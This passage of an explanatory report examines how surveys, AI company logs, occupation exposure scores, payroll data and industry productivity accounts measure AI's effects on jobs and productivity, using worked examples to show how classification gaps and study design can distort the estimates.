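| Fraud model built by the bank | Yes, if the manager thinks of it as AI | Not in a survey about generative AI | At most, a bill for computing | No |
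| Free assistant used by loan officers | Probably not | Yes | No | Conversations, usually without the employer's name |

To study jobs, AI companies have to connect conversations to occupations. For its Economic Index, Anthropic has used its model Claude to match conversations to the tasks in O\*NET. Because O\*NET lists thousands of tasks, Claude first chooses a broad group, then narrows the choice. Analysts then add up the conversations for each occupation based on the tasks O\*NET assigns to it. Automated matching also lets the company publish totals without employees reading individual conversations.

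The result describes the kind of work in a conversation, which may not match the user's occupation. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 conversations are about fixing computer code, but professional developers started only 200 of them and students and accountants started the rest. The method would assign 30% of conversations to software development, although developers accounted for 20%. O\*NET's task lists also have gaps, so the method will put a new task under the nearest old one.

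Conversation shares are also a poor measure of growth. If conversations about code rise from 400,000 to 600,000 while the total doubles from 1 million to 2 million, their share falls from 40% to 30% even though people are using AI for code more than before. Conversation counts don't measure working time either, because a quick question can count the same as a program that took all afternoon. Each company also has data only on its own users, so if programmers prefer one model and marketers prefer another, the two companies' logs will show different patterns of use in the same economy. Published studies may also leave out business customers whose contracts restrict the use of their data, which would remove some of the heaviest users at work.

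### Choosing a source

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for workers' use of generative AI, and the SBU as an upper limit on access. Other sources suit other questions:

| Question | Most suitable source | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What share of American firms has adopted AI? | BTOS | Probably misses informal use; wording changed in 2025 |
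| What share of American workers uses generative AI at work? | RPS | Leaves out other kinds of AI |
| How many American workers could have access to AI through their employer? | SBU, as an upper limit | One light use makes the whole firm a user |
| Which EU countries have the highest adoption? | Eurostat's survey | Leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees |
| Do American workers use AI more than European ones? | The surveys of workers by Bick and colleagues | Covers only some European countries |
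| How fast is adoption growing in one country? | One survey with an unchanged question, such as Canada's for 2024–2026 | The level may still be wrong |
| Are firms starting or stopping paid use? | Payment records | Cover one company's customers and miss free use |
| What kinds of task do people give to a chatbot? | AI companies' logs | Cover one company's users, whose jobs are often unknown |

None of these sources gives a good estimate of how much work AI does across an economy. The RPS comes closest for American workers because it records how often they use generative AI. But it counts someone who asks one question a day as a daily user, the same as someone who works with AI all day. Payment records show spending but not how much work it supports, and the work recorded in logs can't be reliably linked to an employer. Combining these sources would require AI companies and payment firms to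 share data with statistical agencies.

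## How do classification gaps affect the evidence on AI and jobs?

Most evidence on AI and jobs comes from comparing occupations, because few datasets record both people's jobs and whether they use AI in them. Researchers estimate which occupations AI could affect most, then check whether employment in those occupations has grown more slowly than elsewhere. Random errors in occupation codes make a real difference look smaller, but other errors can exaggerate a difference or create a false one. The clearest decline in employment so far is among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations AI could affect most. Its estimated size depends on the data and how researchers handle the codes, and nobody has established how much of the decline AI caused.

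### From a task list to an employment gap

The method starts by giving each occupation an exposure score. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, describe several ways to build one. In a widely used version by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, human raters or the language model GPT-4 go through each occupation's tasks in the O\*NET database. They judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, either alone or with extra tools such as additional software. Tasks that need extra tools count half:

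exposure = (tasks a model alone could speed up + ½ × tasks that need extra tools) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a loan officer has 20 tasks. A model alone could halve the time for six of them, a model with extra software could do so for another eight, and the other six wouldn't get much faster. The tasks that need extra software count half, so the score is (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.5.

Felten, Raj and Seamans built their score by asking about 2,000 online gig workers how closely various uses of AI relate to human abilities, then weighting the answers by how much each occupation relies on those abilities. Webb's score measures how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with that of job tasks.

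Researchers then use occupation codes to attach the scores to employment records, rank the occupations, and compare groups with high and low scores. The best-known such study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five exposure groups.

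Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. Nearly half of the roughly 21-point gap between the two changes comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

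### Where the method can go wrong

A score is outdated if it relies on an outdated task list or AI system. Some O\*NET task lists predate ChatGPT, and a score based on GPT-4 may be too low for jobs that only later systems can do.

Matching AI exposure scores to payroll records can add errors. ADP's researchers assign more than 7,000 standard job titles to codes from the 2010 edition of the SOC, but the Eloundou scores use a more detailed version of the 2018 codes, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had to convert the scores with a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose one old code became two new ones, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. A simple average gives the old code 0.5, but the correct figure is 0.6 if three-quarters of its workers belong to the first new code.

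A code can also be accurate but too broad. One category in the payroll study combines bartenders with baristas and fast-food workers, so they all get the same exposure. Exposure groups are broader still. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, reports that the difference in growth came largely from workers without a bachelor's degree. But men and women in exposed occupations often do different jobs; in the payroll data, men in the most exposed group are more likely to do technical work such as software development. The difference in growth could therefore reflect demand for particular jobs rather than AI affecting men and women differently.

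Exposure scores also don't show whether workers use AI. Loan officers at two banks get the same score even if one bank bans AI and the other relies on it. Researchers can seldom correct this with survey data. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics' *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that household surveys collect occupations but little about employers, while business surveys generally don't collect occupations. ADP's data don't help because the firms are anonymous.

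Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states by how much their residents used Anthropic's model Claude, relative to the size of the labour force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most in the states with the heaviest use and least in those with the lightest. This suggests that the exposure scores partly reflect actual use, but states that use a lot of AI may also have more technology companies and a different mix of jobs, which could also explain the pattern.

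A high AI exposure score doesn't show who would lose work. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. If AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, the firm may give that worker some of the others' duties and lay off one of the less skilled workers. If the less skilled workers are in an occupation with a low score, a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations would show jobs disappearing in the unexposed group and would make AI appear to help employment in the exposed group.

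Combining several scores reduces the influence of any one of them but doesn't solve these problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) ranks occupations on each of five measures, recording for each occupation the share of others that score lower. An occupation ranked at 0.9 is more exposed than 90% of the others, even if AI could do only a little of its work.

### How random miscoding shrinks a gap

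Suppose 80% of the jobs coded as exposed really are exposed, and 90% of those coded as unexposed really are unexposed. Let *e* be employment growth in truly exposed jobs and *u* growth in truly unexposed ones. Each coded group is then a mixture:

growth of jobs coded exposed = 0.8*e* + 0.2*u*

growth of jobs coded unexposed = 0.1*e* + 0.9*u*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the measured gap:

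measured gap = 0.7*e* − 0.7*u* = 0.7 × (*e* − *u*)

If truly exposed jobs shrink by 6% and the others grow by 4%, the real gap is 10 points. The data will show a fall of 4% in jobs coded exposed and growth of 3% in jobs coded unexposed, which is a gap of only 7 points. More generally, if *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that have the right code:

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true gap

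With shares of 60% and 70%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 3 points. If the shares add up to 100%, the codes contain no information about exposure and the measured gap is zero.

This result assumes that miscoded jobs grow at the same rate as other jobs of their true kind, and that the shares stay the same over time. If both assumptions hold, miscoding can't create a gap where none exists, because 0.7 times zero is zero. So random miscoding is a greater concern for studies that find no effect, particularly small ones. A survey large enough to detect a gap of 10 points might be too small to distinguish a gap of 7 points from chance.

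### How other errors can exaggerate a gap

The misplaced jobs may not be typical. Suppose 20% of the jobs coded as exposed are there by mistake, and most of these are in a line of work that is shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, so that employment in the misplaced jobs has fallen by 20%. Employment in the group coded as exposed then changes by 0.8 × (−6%) + 0.2 × (−20%), or −8.8%. If the other group still grows by 3%, the measured gap is 11.8 points, larger than the real gap of 10.

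Changes in how jobs are coded over time can create a false gap in employment growth between exposed and unexposed occupations. Imagine 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed jobs, with nobody losing or gaining a job. If employers give 50 of the exposed workers new titles that belong to unexposed occupations, exposed employment appears to fall by 5% and unexposed employment to rise by 5%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

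Missing codes can have a similar effect. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the ADP sample, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors filled gaps from the same worker's other records where they could. The measured decline for young workers in the most exposed group depends on how they did this:

| Treatment of missing codes | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leave out workers without a code | −8% |
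| Use the worker's most recent earlier code | −7% |
| Use an earlier code or, failing that, a later one | −12% |

The main results use the last method. The study concludes that this choice doesn't drive its findings. That is fair for the overall pattern, since employment in the least exposed groups grew under all three methods, but the size of the decline depends on the method. One possible reason is that a later record can supply a missing code for November 2022 but not for June 2026, when the data end. Using later records would then add workers mainly to the earlier months and make growth look weaker. This would distort the comparison between groups only if missing codes were more common in some occupations than in others.

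A stricter test in the same study compares exposure groups within the same firm, which filters out anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally. In the first version, from August 2025, this test showed a relative decline of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed group. With the revised data, that decline was about 5% and no longer statistically significant. The decline for the second most exposed group grew from about 10% to 12%.

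The revision improved the conversion between code editions, filled in missing codes and added nearly a year of data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the coding changes. But the new conversion could have produced this kind of shift if it moved some shrinking occupations from the top group to the one below. The finding for the two groups combined is therefore more reliable than the difference between them.

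### What else could explain the decline among young workers

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested several other explanations. For this they used firms present since 2018 and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| Difference they adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
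| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them barely changes the results. The adjustment doesn't fully rule out interest rates as an explanation, because the measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may not capture how the later increases affected office jobs.

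Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but the change is hard to interpret. If graduates' jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjusted figure is better. But AI may be especially good at work that depends on what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. A range of roughly 9 to 18 points is more reasonable than either figure alone.

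Some of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Compared with the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall brought it back to its 2018–19 level around the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 came later and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

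The pattern by age is evidence that coding errors alone did not produce the result. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and a faulty conversion table would have affected them too. Coding errors could explain the difference only if they were concentrated in junior job titles. Five other exposure scores also give declines of 10% to 13% for young workers in the most exposed group, but all of these scores use the same job codes, so their agreement is a better check on the scores than on the coding.

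Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. Anthropic (2026) explains that causes are easier to identify when effects are large and sudden, as when unemployment jumped in the first weeks of the pandemic. AI has spread more gradually, alongside changes in interest rates and remote work.

### Studies that find little change

Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. The most exposed workers were also no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations. The payroll study also found no widespread job losses from AI. Across all ages, employment in its most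 exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The Budget Lab at Yale takes a different approach. Instead of relying only on exposure scores, its researchers measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, using a dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of the change in each one's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs

If one occupation's share falls from 50% to 45% and two others rise from 30% to 33% and from 20% to 22%, the index is ½ × (5 + 3 + 2), or 5%. This is the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to produce the new mix.

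Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the Yale Budget Lab's results for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broad stability. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was widespread at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

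The index can detect only changes in how workers are distributed across codes. When the newspaper went from 40 reporters and 10 editors to 20 reporters and 15 editors, the reporters' share fell from 80% to 57%. The index for the newsroom is therefore 23% if the two jobs have separate codes, but zero if they share one. It would also be zero if every reporter kept the same job but spent the day checking AI drafts. Kertai (2026), in *Getting AI’s Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, argues that such changes in tasks often come before changes in employment. A stable mix of occupations is therefore good evidence against mass displacement so far but weak evidence that work has stayed the same.

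Findings from outside the United States are also mixed. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The two results are compatible, because if a firm of 100 people that normally replaces ten leavers a year cuts its hiring by a fifth, it hires eight and its headcount falls by only 2%.

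Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause such as a weak economy, but AI could still have had a smaller additional effect in exposed jobs.

### Which disagreements could come from classification

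The choice of exposure score explains some of the disagreement. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis with five scores. With two of them, both based on language models' ratings of tasks, they found that unemployment rose more among the most exposed workers, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Goldschlag notes that Dominski and Lee (2025), who also combined the CPS with exposure scores, linked exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

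Small samples are probably a bigger reason than occupation coding that the CPS shows no clear decline in employment among young workers. In a typical month, the survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. Even with perfect codes, a few more or fewer people would look like a large change in employment.

The American Community Survey, a much larger annual household survey, provides a better check on the payroll figures. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the same exposure groups to both sources and compared growth from 2022 to 2024 for workers aged 22 to 25. These are the gaps between the most and least exposed fifths:

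| Industries | ADP payroll records | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

Classification could contribute to the difference, because ADP codes job titles and descriptions while the Census Bureau codes what households report. But a general coding problem should also have appeared in professional services, information and finance, where the sources agree closely. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's revised population weights. Without weights, the figure for education, health and public administration falls from +24.5 points to +11.2. ADP's sample also has too many large firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period. If young people found similar jobs at new companies,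 the payroll data would show a job loss that didn't occur in the economy as a whole.

Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied a very similar method to the ADP data, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work weakened. The two studies used different samples and also defined junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler used a seniority label for each role, while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used age. A 24-year-old in a senior role, or a 45-year-old who has just changed careers, would count as junior in one study but not the other.

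Occupation codes also make it particularly hard to measure AI's effect on new graduates. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and can't be counted in an exposed group. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in a less exposed occupation. The unemployment rate for exposed occupations could therefore stay low even if graduates struggled to enter them.

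*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, avoids this by measuring exposure to AI by college major. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration for graduates as a whole. In CPS data for summer 2026, unemployment among recent graduates hadn't risen significantly relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was similar when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Their main comparison doesn't depend on occupation codes, so miscoding can't explain the result. Both papers can be right, because losses among graduates with the most exposed majors may be too small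 to show in the average for all graduates. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was more available, so AI may not be the only cause of graduates' difficulties.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI requires no occupation codes or exposure scores. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

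Counts of AI-related layoffs depend on the reasons companies give. An executive may blame AI for cuts that follow weak sales or overhiring, because it makes the company look efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but hasn't taken over anyone's work. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that American technology companies announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and cited AI for nearly half of them, though some analysts consider AI a catch-all excuse.

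These attributions may become less reliable. Goldschlag expects firms to find it harder to judge AI's effects the longer they use it, because they also reorganise and make other investments around it. He also thinks household surveys are poorly suited to asking why layoffs happened, since workers may not know.

Even if every company gave an accurate reason, the count would miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. Suppose 30 of a bank's 100 call-centre agents leave in a year, and the bank uses AI instead of replacing them. It then has 30 fewer jobs without having laid anyone off. This kind of change appears to be common among young workers. In the payroll data, they left exposed jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the gap with less exposed jobs opened because firms hired fewer of them. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise report that AI's effects may be appearing as slower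 hiring rather than higher unemployment.

The count can also overstate the net loss of jobs. A company that lays off 500 support staff and hires 300 engineers still adds 500 to the total. Laid-off workers may also find new jobs quickly. The 208,000 figure is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the number of jobs lost to AI.

Unemployment insurance claims offer a partial check, because they record people who lost jobs rather than what companies announced. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* describes a California tracker in which claims rose among workers highly exposed to AI who had advanced education, or who worked in San Francisco or the technology sector. The tracker's creators caution that other economic changes could explain the pattern. Claims also leave out most graduates looking for a first job, since people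 generally need a recent work history to qualify.

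## Can industry statistics show whether AI has raised productivity?

Productivity is the ratio of output to inputs. Government agencies measure both by industry, so economists who look for AI's effect on productivity usually compare industries rather than occupations. American industries with the highest reported AI use have had faster productivity growth since 2021. This is weak evidence that AI was the cause, because the comparison depends on a handful of industries, several of which make AI, and the economy was recovering from the pandemic during those years.

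### How the comparison works

The most detailed attempt is the February 2026 paper by Highfill and Samuels. They had Census figures on AI use for 19 private sectors, and figures on output, inputs and total factor productivity (TFP) for 61 narrower industries. They assigned each industry its sector's AI-use figure and labelled the top quarter of sectors "AI-intensive". In the 2022 figures, these were information, professional services, real estate and rental, management of companies, and education, which together contain 11 of the 61 industries.

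Looking only at how these 11 industries changed after 2021 would credit AI with anything that affected the whole economy. Comparing them with other industries only after 2021 would credit AI with any lead they already had. A method called difference-in-differences tries to avoid both errors by comparing the changes in the two groups:

estimate = (AI-intensive after − AI-intensive before) − (others after − others before)

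The estimates below follow from the averages in the paper, which count every industry equally:

| Average, % a year | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–2023 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–2023 | Estimate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.1 |
| Growth of output per hour | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | +1.3 |
| Labour's contribution to output growth | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.8 |

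TFP growth rose by about 1.3 points in AI-intensive industries and fell by 0.9 points in other industries, which gives the headline estimate of 2.1 points. About two-fifths of that estimate comes from the slowdown in other industries. Nearly all of the corresponding estimate for output per hour comes from slower growth in other industries, because growth in AI-intensive industries hardly changed.

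The paper bases its finding that AI saves labour on the last row. But labour contributed slightly more to growth in AI-intensive industries after 2021 than before. The estimate is negative because labour's contribution rose much more in other industries, including hotels and restaurants, which were rehiring after the pandemic.

### A different year gives a different answer

Highfill and Samuels repeated the exercise, choosing the AI-intensive sectors by their AI use in 2018. Four of the five sectors stayed the same, but finance and insurance replaced education. The accounts divide finance into four industries and treat education as one, so the group grew from 11 industries to 14, with ten in both versions.

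This small change more than halved the TFP estimate, from 2.1 points to 0.9, and the new figure was not statistically significant. The estimate for labour's contribution was −0.9 points and remained significant despite the change of year, but it still depends on the hiring recovery in other industries.

The two TFP estimates are compatible. Their standard errors imply widely overlapping 95% ranges, roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points for the first and −1.2 to 3.0 for the second. These ranges are probably too narrow, since standard methods tend to understate uncertainty when only five of 19 sectors are in the group of interest. The main estimate depends on 22 observations of AI-intensive industries, from 11 industries observed for two years.

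### Where the weaknesses come from

The Census Bureau publishes survey data on AI use for some narrower industries, but not consistently, so Highfill and Samuels had to use whole sectors. Film studios and software publishers therefore get the same label, as do law firms and computer consultants. Makers of chips and servers are in the comparison group because manufacturing as a whole was not AI-intensive. If AI made those factories more productive, the gain would count as evidence against an effect of AI on productivity.

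An industry counted as AI-intensive for 2022 if a little over 7% of its firms reported using or testing AI. With a threshold this low, it is hard to believe that AI use alone explains the size of the estimate. If AI users produced a fifth of the output in these industries, their TFP would have had to grow almost 11 points a year faster to raise the average by 2.1 points. If they produced half, it would still have had to grow more than four points a year faster.

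The ranking of sectors is also uncertain. Because the Census surveys offered different sets of answers, the paper could not rank sectors by how heavily their firms used AI. It also counted the many "don't know" answers as not using AI, so finance could have dropped out of the top group because more of its managers gave that answer rather than because other sectors overtook it.

Another problem is that the 11 industries include AI producers. BEA (2026) points out that publishing includes packaged software, and that data processing, which includes cloud storage, is directly connected to providing AI. If a software publisher sells a popular AI product, TFP in publishing can rise without any gain for its customers. Research on computers in the early 2000s separated the industries that made them from those that used them. This is harder for AI because its main producers often sell other things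 too, so Highfill and Samuels did not try to separate the two. They assumed that the effect of using AI outweighs the effect of making it.

Difference-in-differences also assumes that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when inflation, higher interest rates, remote work and the end of pandemic restrictions affected office industries differently from farms, factories and restaurants. ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of 2022, so generative AI can explain very little of that year's growth.

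### Why young workers appear to gain in one study and lose in another

The same paper estimates that employment of people under 25, relative to people aged 25 to 44, grew about 2.2 points a year faster in AI-intensive industries. By contrast, the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The industry result mostly reflects a change from earlier years. Before 2022, employment in AI-intensive industries grew 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly for the under-25s than for the older group. In 2022–2023 it grew 1.8 points faster for the under-25s, almost the same gap as in other industries. The result was not statistically significant when Highfill and Samuels based the analysis on AI use in 2018.

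Both findings could still be right, because an industry contains many occupations. Suppose an industry employs 100 people under 25, of whom 40 are junior programmers and 60 do work less exposed to AI, such as helping on film sets or showing flats to tenants. If the number of programmers falls by 10% and the number of other young workers grows by 15%, the industry has 36 programmers and 69 others. Its young workforce has grown by 5%, even though an occupation study would report a 10% fall in exposed jobs. Hourly pay for under-25s in AI-intensive industries also fell relative to the older group, which a shift towards lower-paid jobs would produce.

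The studies also cover different age groups and years. The industry data include teenagers and stop in 2023, while the payroll data start at age 22 and run to June 2026. The main version of the industry study includes banks, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, in its comparison group.

### Costs and prices

If AI makes an industry more efficient, competition may force its firms to charge less. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, applied the same method to prices. They estimate that output prices in AI-intensive industries rose about 2.3 points a year less than expected from the earlier pattern, or 2.4 points less with the 2018 measure of AI use.

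Average price growth in AI-intensive industries rose from 1.2% a year before 2022 to 2.3% afterwards, while in other industries it rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. The estimate therefore reflects the larger rise in inflation in other industries, not a fall in prices in AI-intensive ones.

The price result also seems more independent of the productivity result than it is. In these accounts, the two are linked by definition:

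growth of output price = contribution of input prices − TFP growth

Adding up the paper's estimates for each input shows where the price gap comes from:

| Source of the slower price growth, points a year | AI use in 2022 | AI use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Input prices | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Faster TFP growth | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| Total, approximately | −2.3 | −2.4 |

The total price gap is stable across the 2018 and 2022 measures, but its explanation differs. With the 2022 measure, almost all of the gap is the TFP estimate with its sign reversed, while with the 2018 measure, most of it comes from input prices, mainly labour.

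In the 2022 version, labour costs added about 0.9 percentage points to annual price growth in AI-intensive industries after 2021, slightly less than before. In other industries, their contribution doubled to 1.9 points, and most of the increase came from workers without a degree. Post-pandemic staff shortages in restaurants and warehouses could explain this pattern at least as well as AI.

Labour's share of output also fell by 0.9 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries and rose by 0.2 in others. This would be consistent with AI replacing workers. Highfill and Samuels say firms might also be holding down pay temporarily to cover the cost of AI, but they don't claim to have identified a cause.

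### Newer estimates for industries

According to BEA, which has since added data for 2024, TFP grew faster in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries than in the whole economy between 2021 and 2024. One of them, real estate, is a doubtful case because the accounts include owner-occupied homes and measure their output with rents but their inputs with a different kind of price. TFP growth in the whole economy slowed slightly, from 0.66% a year in 1997–2021 to 0.60% in 2021–2024. The information sector, where AI use is especially high, contributed 0.11 percentage points of the 0.60%, about the same as before.

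Later data on output per hour look more favourable to AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, compared industries' AI use in the BTOS with their productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. Productivity typically grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where AI use was ten percentage points higher. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but only 3% of the variation in how much their contributions to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported less AI use.

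In *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, Davis used exposure scores instead of reported use. Since the start of 2024, output per hour has grown by 3.7% a year in information, finance and professional services, the three most exposed American sectors, and by 1.7% in the rest of the economy. These sectors account for 16% of hours worked and 40% of the productivity gains. The pattern did not appear in the EU as a whole, but exposed sectors did relatively better in countries where people use Anthropic's model Claude more.

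The European comparison makes a purely American explanation, such as the timing of the US recovery, less likely, but it doesn't separate AI users from AI producers. The United States has both heavy AI use and most of the largest AI and cloud companies, whose sales count towards the same three sectors. The same caution applies to the unusually fast productivity growth in the information sector that FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) describes.

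In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) separate the part of the economy that develops new technology from the part that uses it in production. They conclude that AI raises total factor productivity in the part that develops technology and the use of intangible capital in the part that uses it, and that AI already materially affects American productivity figures. Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, think the effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably began with forces that predate generative AI.

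Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, including the servers in data centres, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) excludes that effect. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* estimates the probability that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025 at 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP.

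### What firms report

Researchers can ask executives directly about AI's effect. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 senior financial executives how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an average gain in revenue per worker of 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' expectations imply 1.8% for 2026. Most of the firms surveyed use AI rather than build it, so AI producers distort these figures much less than they distort industry data.

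The executives reported larger gains when asked directly about output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue gains lag behind efficiency gains. The figures are also rough, because executives chose from ranges and the calculation uses the midpoint of each, so a firm whose revenue rose by 1% because of AI counts as having gained 3%.

Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives in four countries saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The average gain could still be 0.6% if a minority of firms gained a lot. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study* that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity in American companies' earnings calls describe gains that executives expect.

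Studies of company accounts also disagree. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no meaningful productivity gain from adoption among the largest listed American companies. It suggests that staff may not use the tools much, or that faster coding doesn't help a firm whose bottleneck is elsewhere. *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, by Babina, He and Jiang (2026), finds gains in recent years, though not in the previous decade. It measures AI investment by the share of a firm's employees who have AI skills. According to the think tank ITIF, a firm whose share grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 points more TFP growth over the six years to 2024, or a little over one point a year.

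The two studies measure different things. Counting employees with AI skills identifies firms that build their own systems but can miss a firm that only buys subscriptions. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that data on invention and data on use can lead to different conclusions. Few studies separate invention from use. One exception, which *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises, uses French data for 2019 and finds that AI made productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought AI rather than developing it.

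### What linking survey answers to output would add

With survey answers linked to the Census Bureau's business records, researchers could compare a bank that uses AI with a similar bank that doesn't. Inflation or a recovery that affected all banks would then largely cancel out. Researchers would also have data on thousands of firms instead of 11 industries. They could check whether a firm's productivity rose before or after it adopted AI, and use answers about selling AI to separate firms that produce it from firms that use it.

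An industry average would have hidden the early losses that McElheran and colleagues found among American factories that adopted AI.

Even with linked data, AI adopters may appear more productive because they are better run than other firms. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output. If AI lets an advertising agency sell twice as many advertisements at half the price, its revenue stays the same. Adjusting revenue with an industry price index can correct for a price cut that all agencies make, but it will understate the output of an agency that cuts its prices alone.

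A firm can also gain by taking sales from its rivals. Suppose two equal-sized firms have constant workforces, and the one that adopts AI takes 10% of the other's sales. Revenue per worker rises by 10% at the adopter and falls by 10% at the other firm, so a comparison of the two shows a gap of 20 points. Only the industry total would show that output hasn't changed.

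## Which policy decisions rest on these figures, and how can the gaps mislead them?

Governments use industry and occupation statistics to decide which training to pay for, whether firms are adopting AI fast enough, how quickly the economy can grow and which companies count as small. The likely error differs from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Figure relied on | Main gap | Likely error | Risk |
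|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and income support | Employment by occupation, ten-year projections | Codes hide tasks and seniority | A fall in junior hiring shows up late | Training for jobs that beginners can't get |
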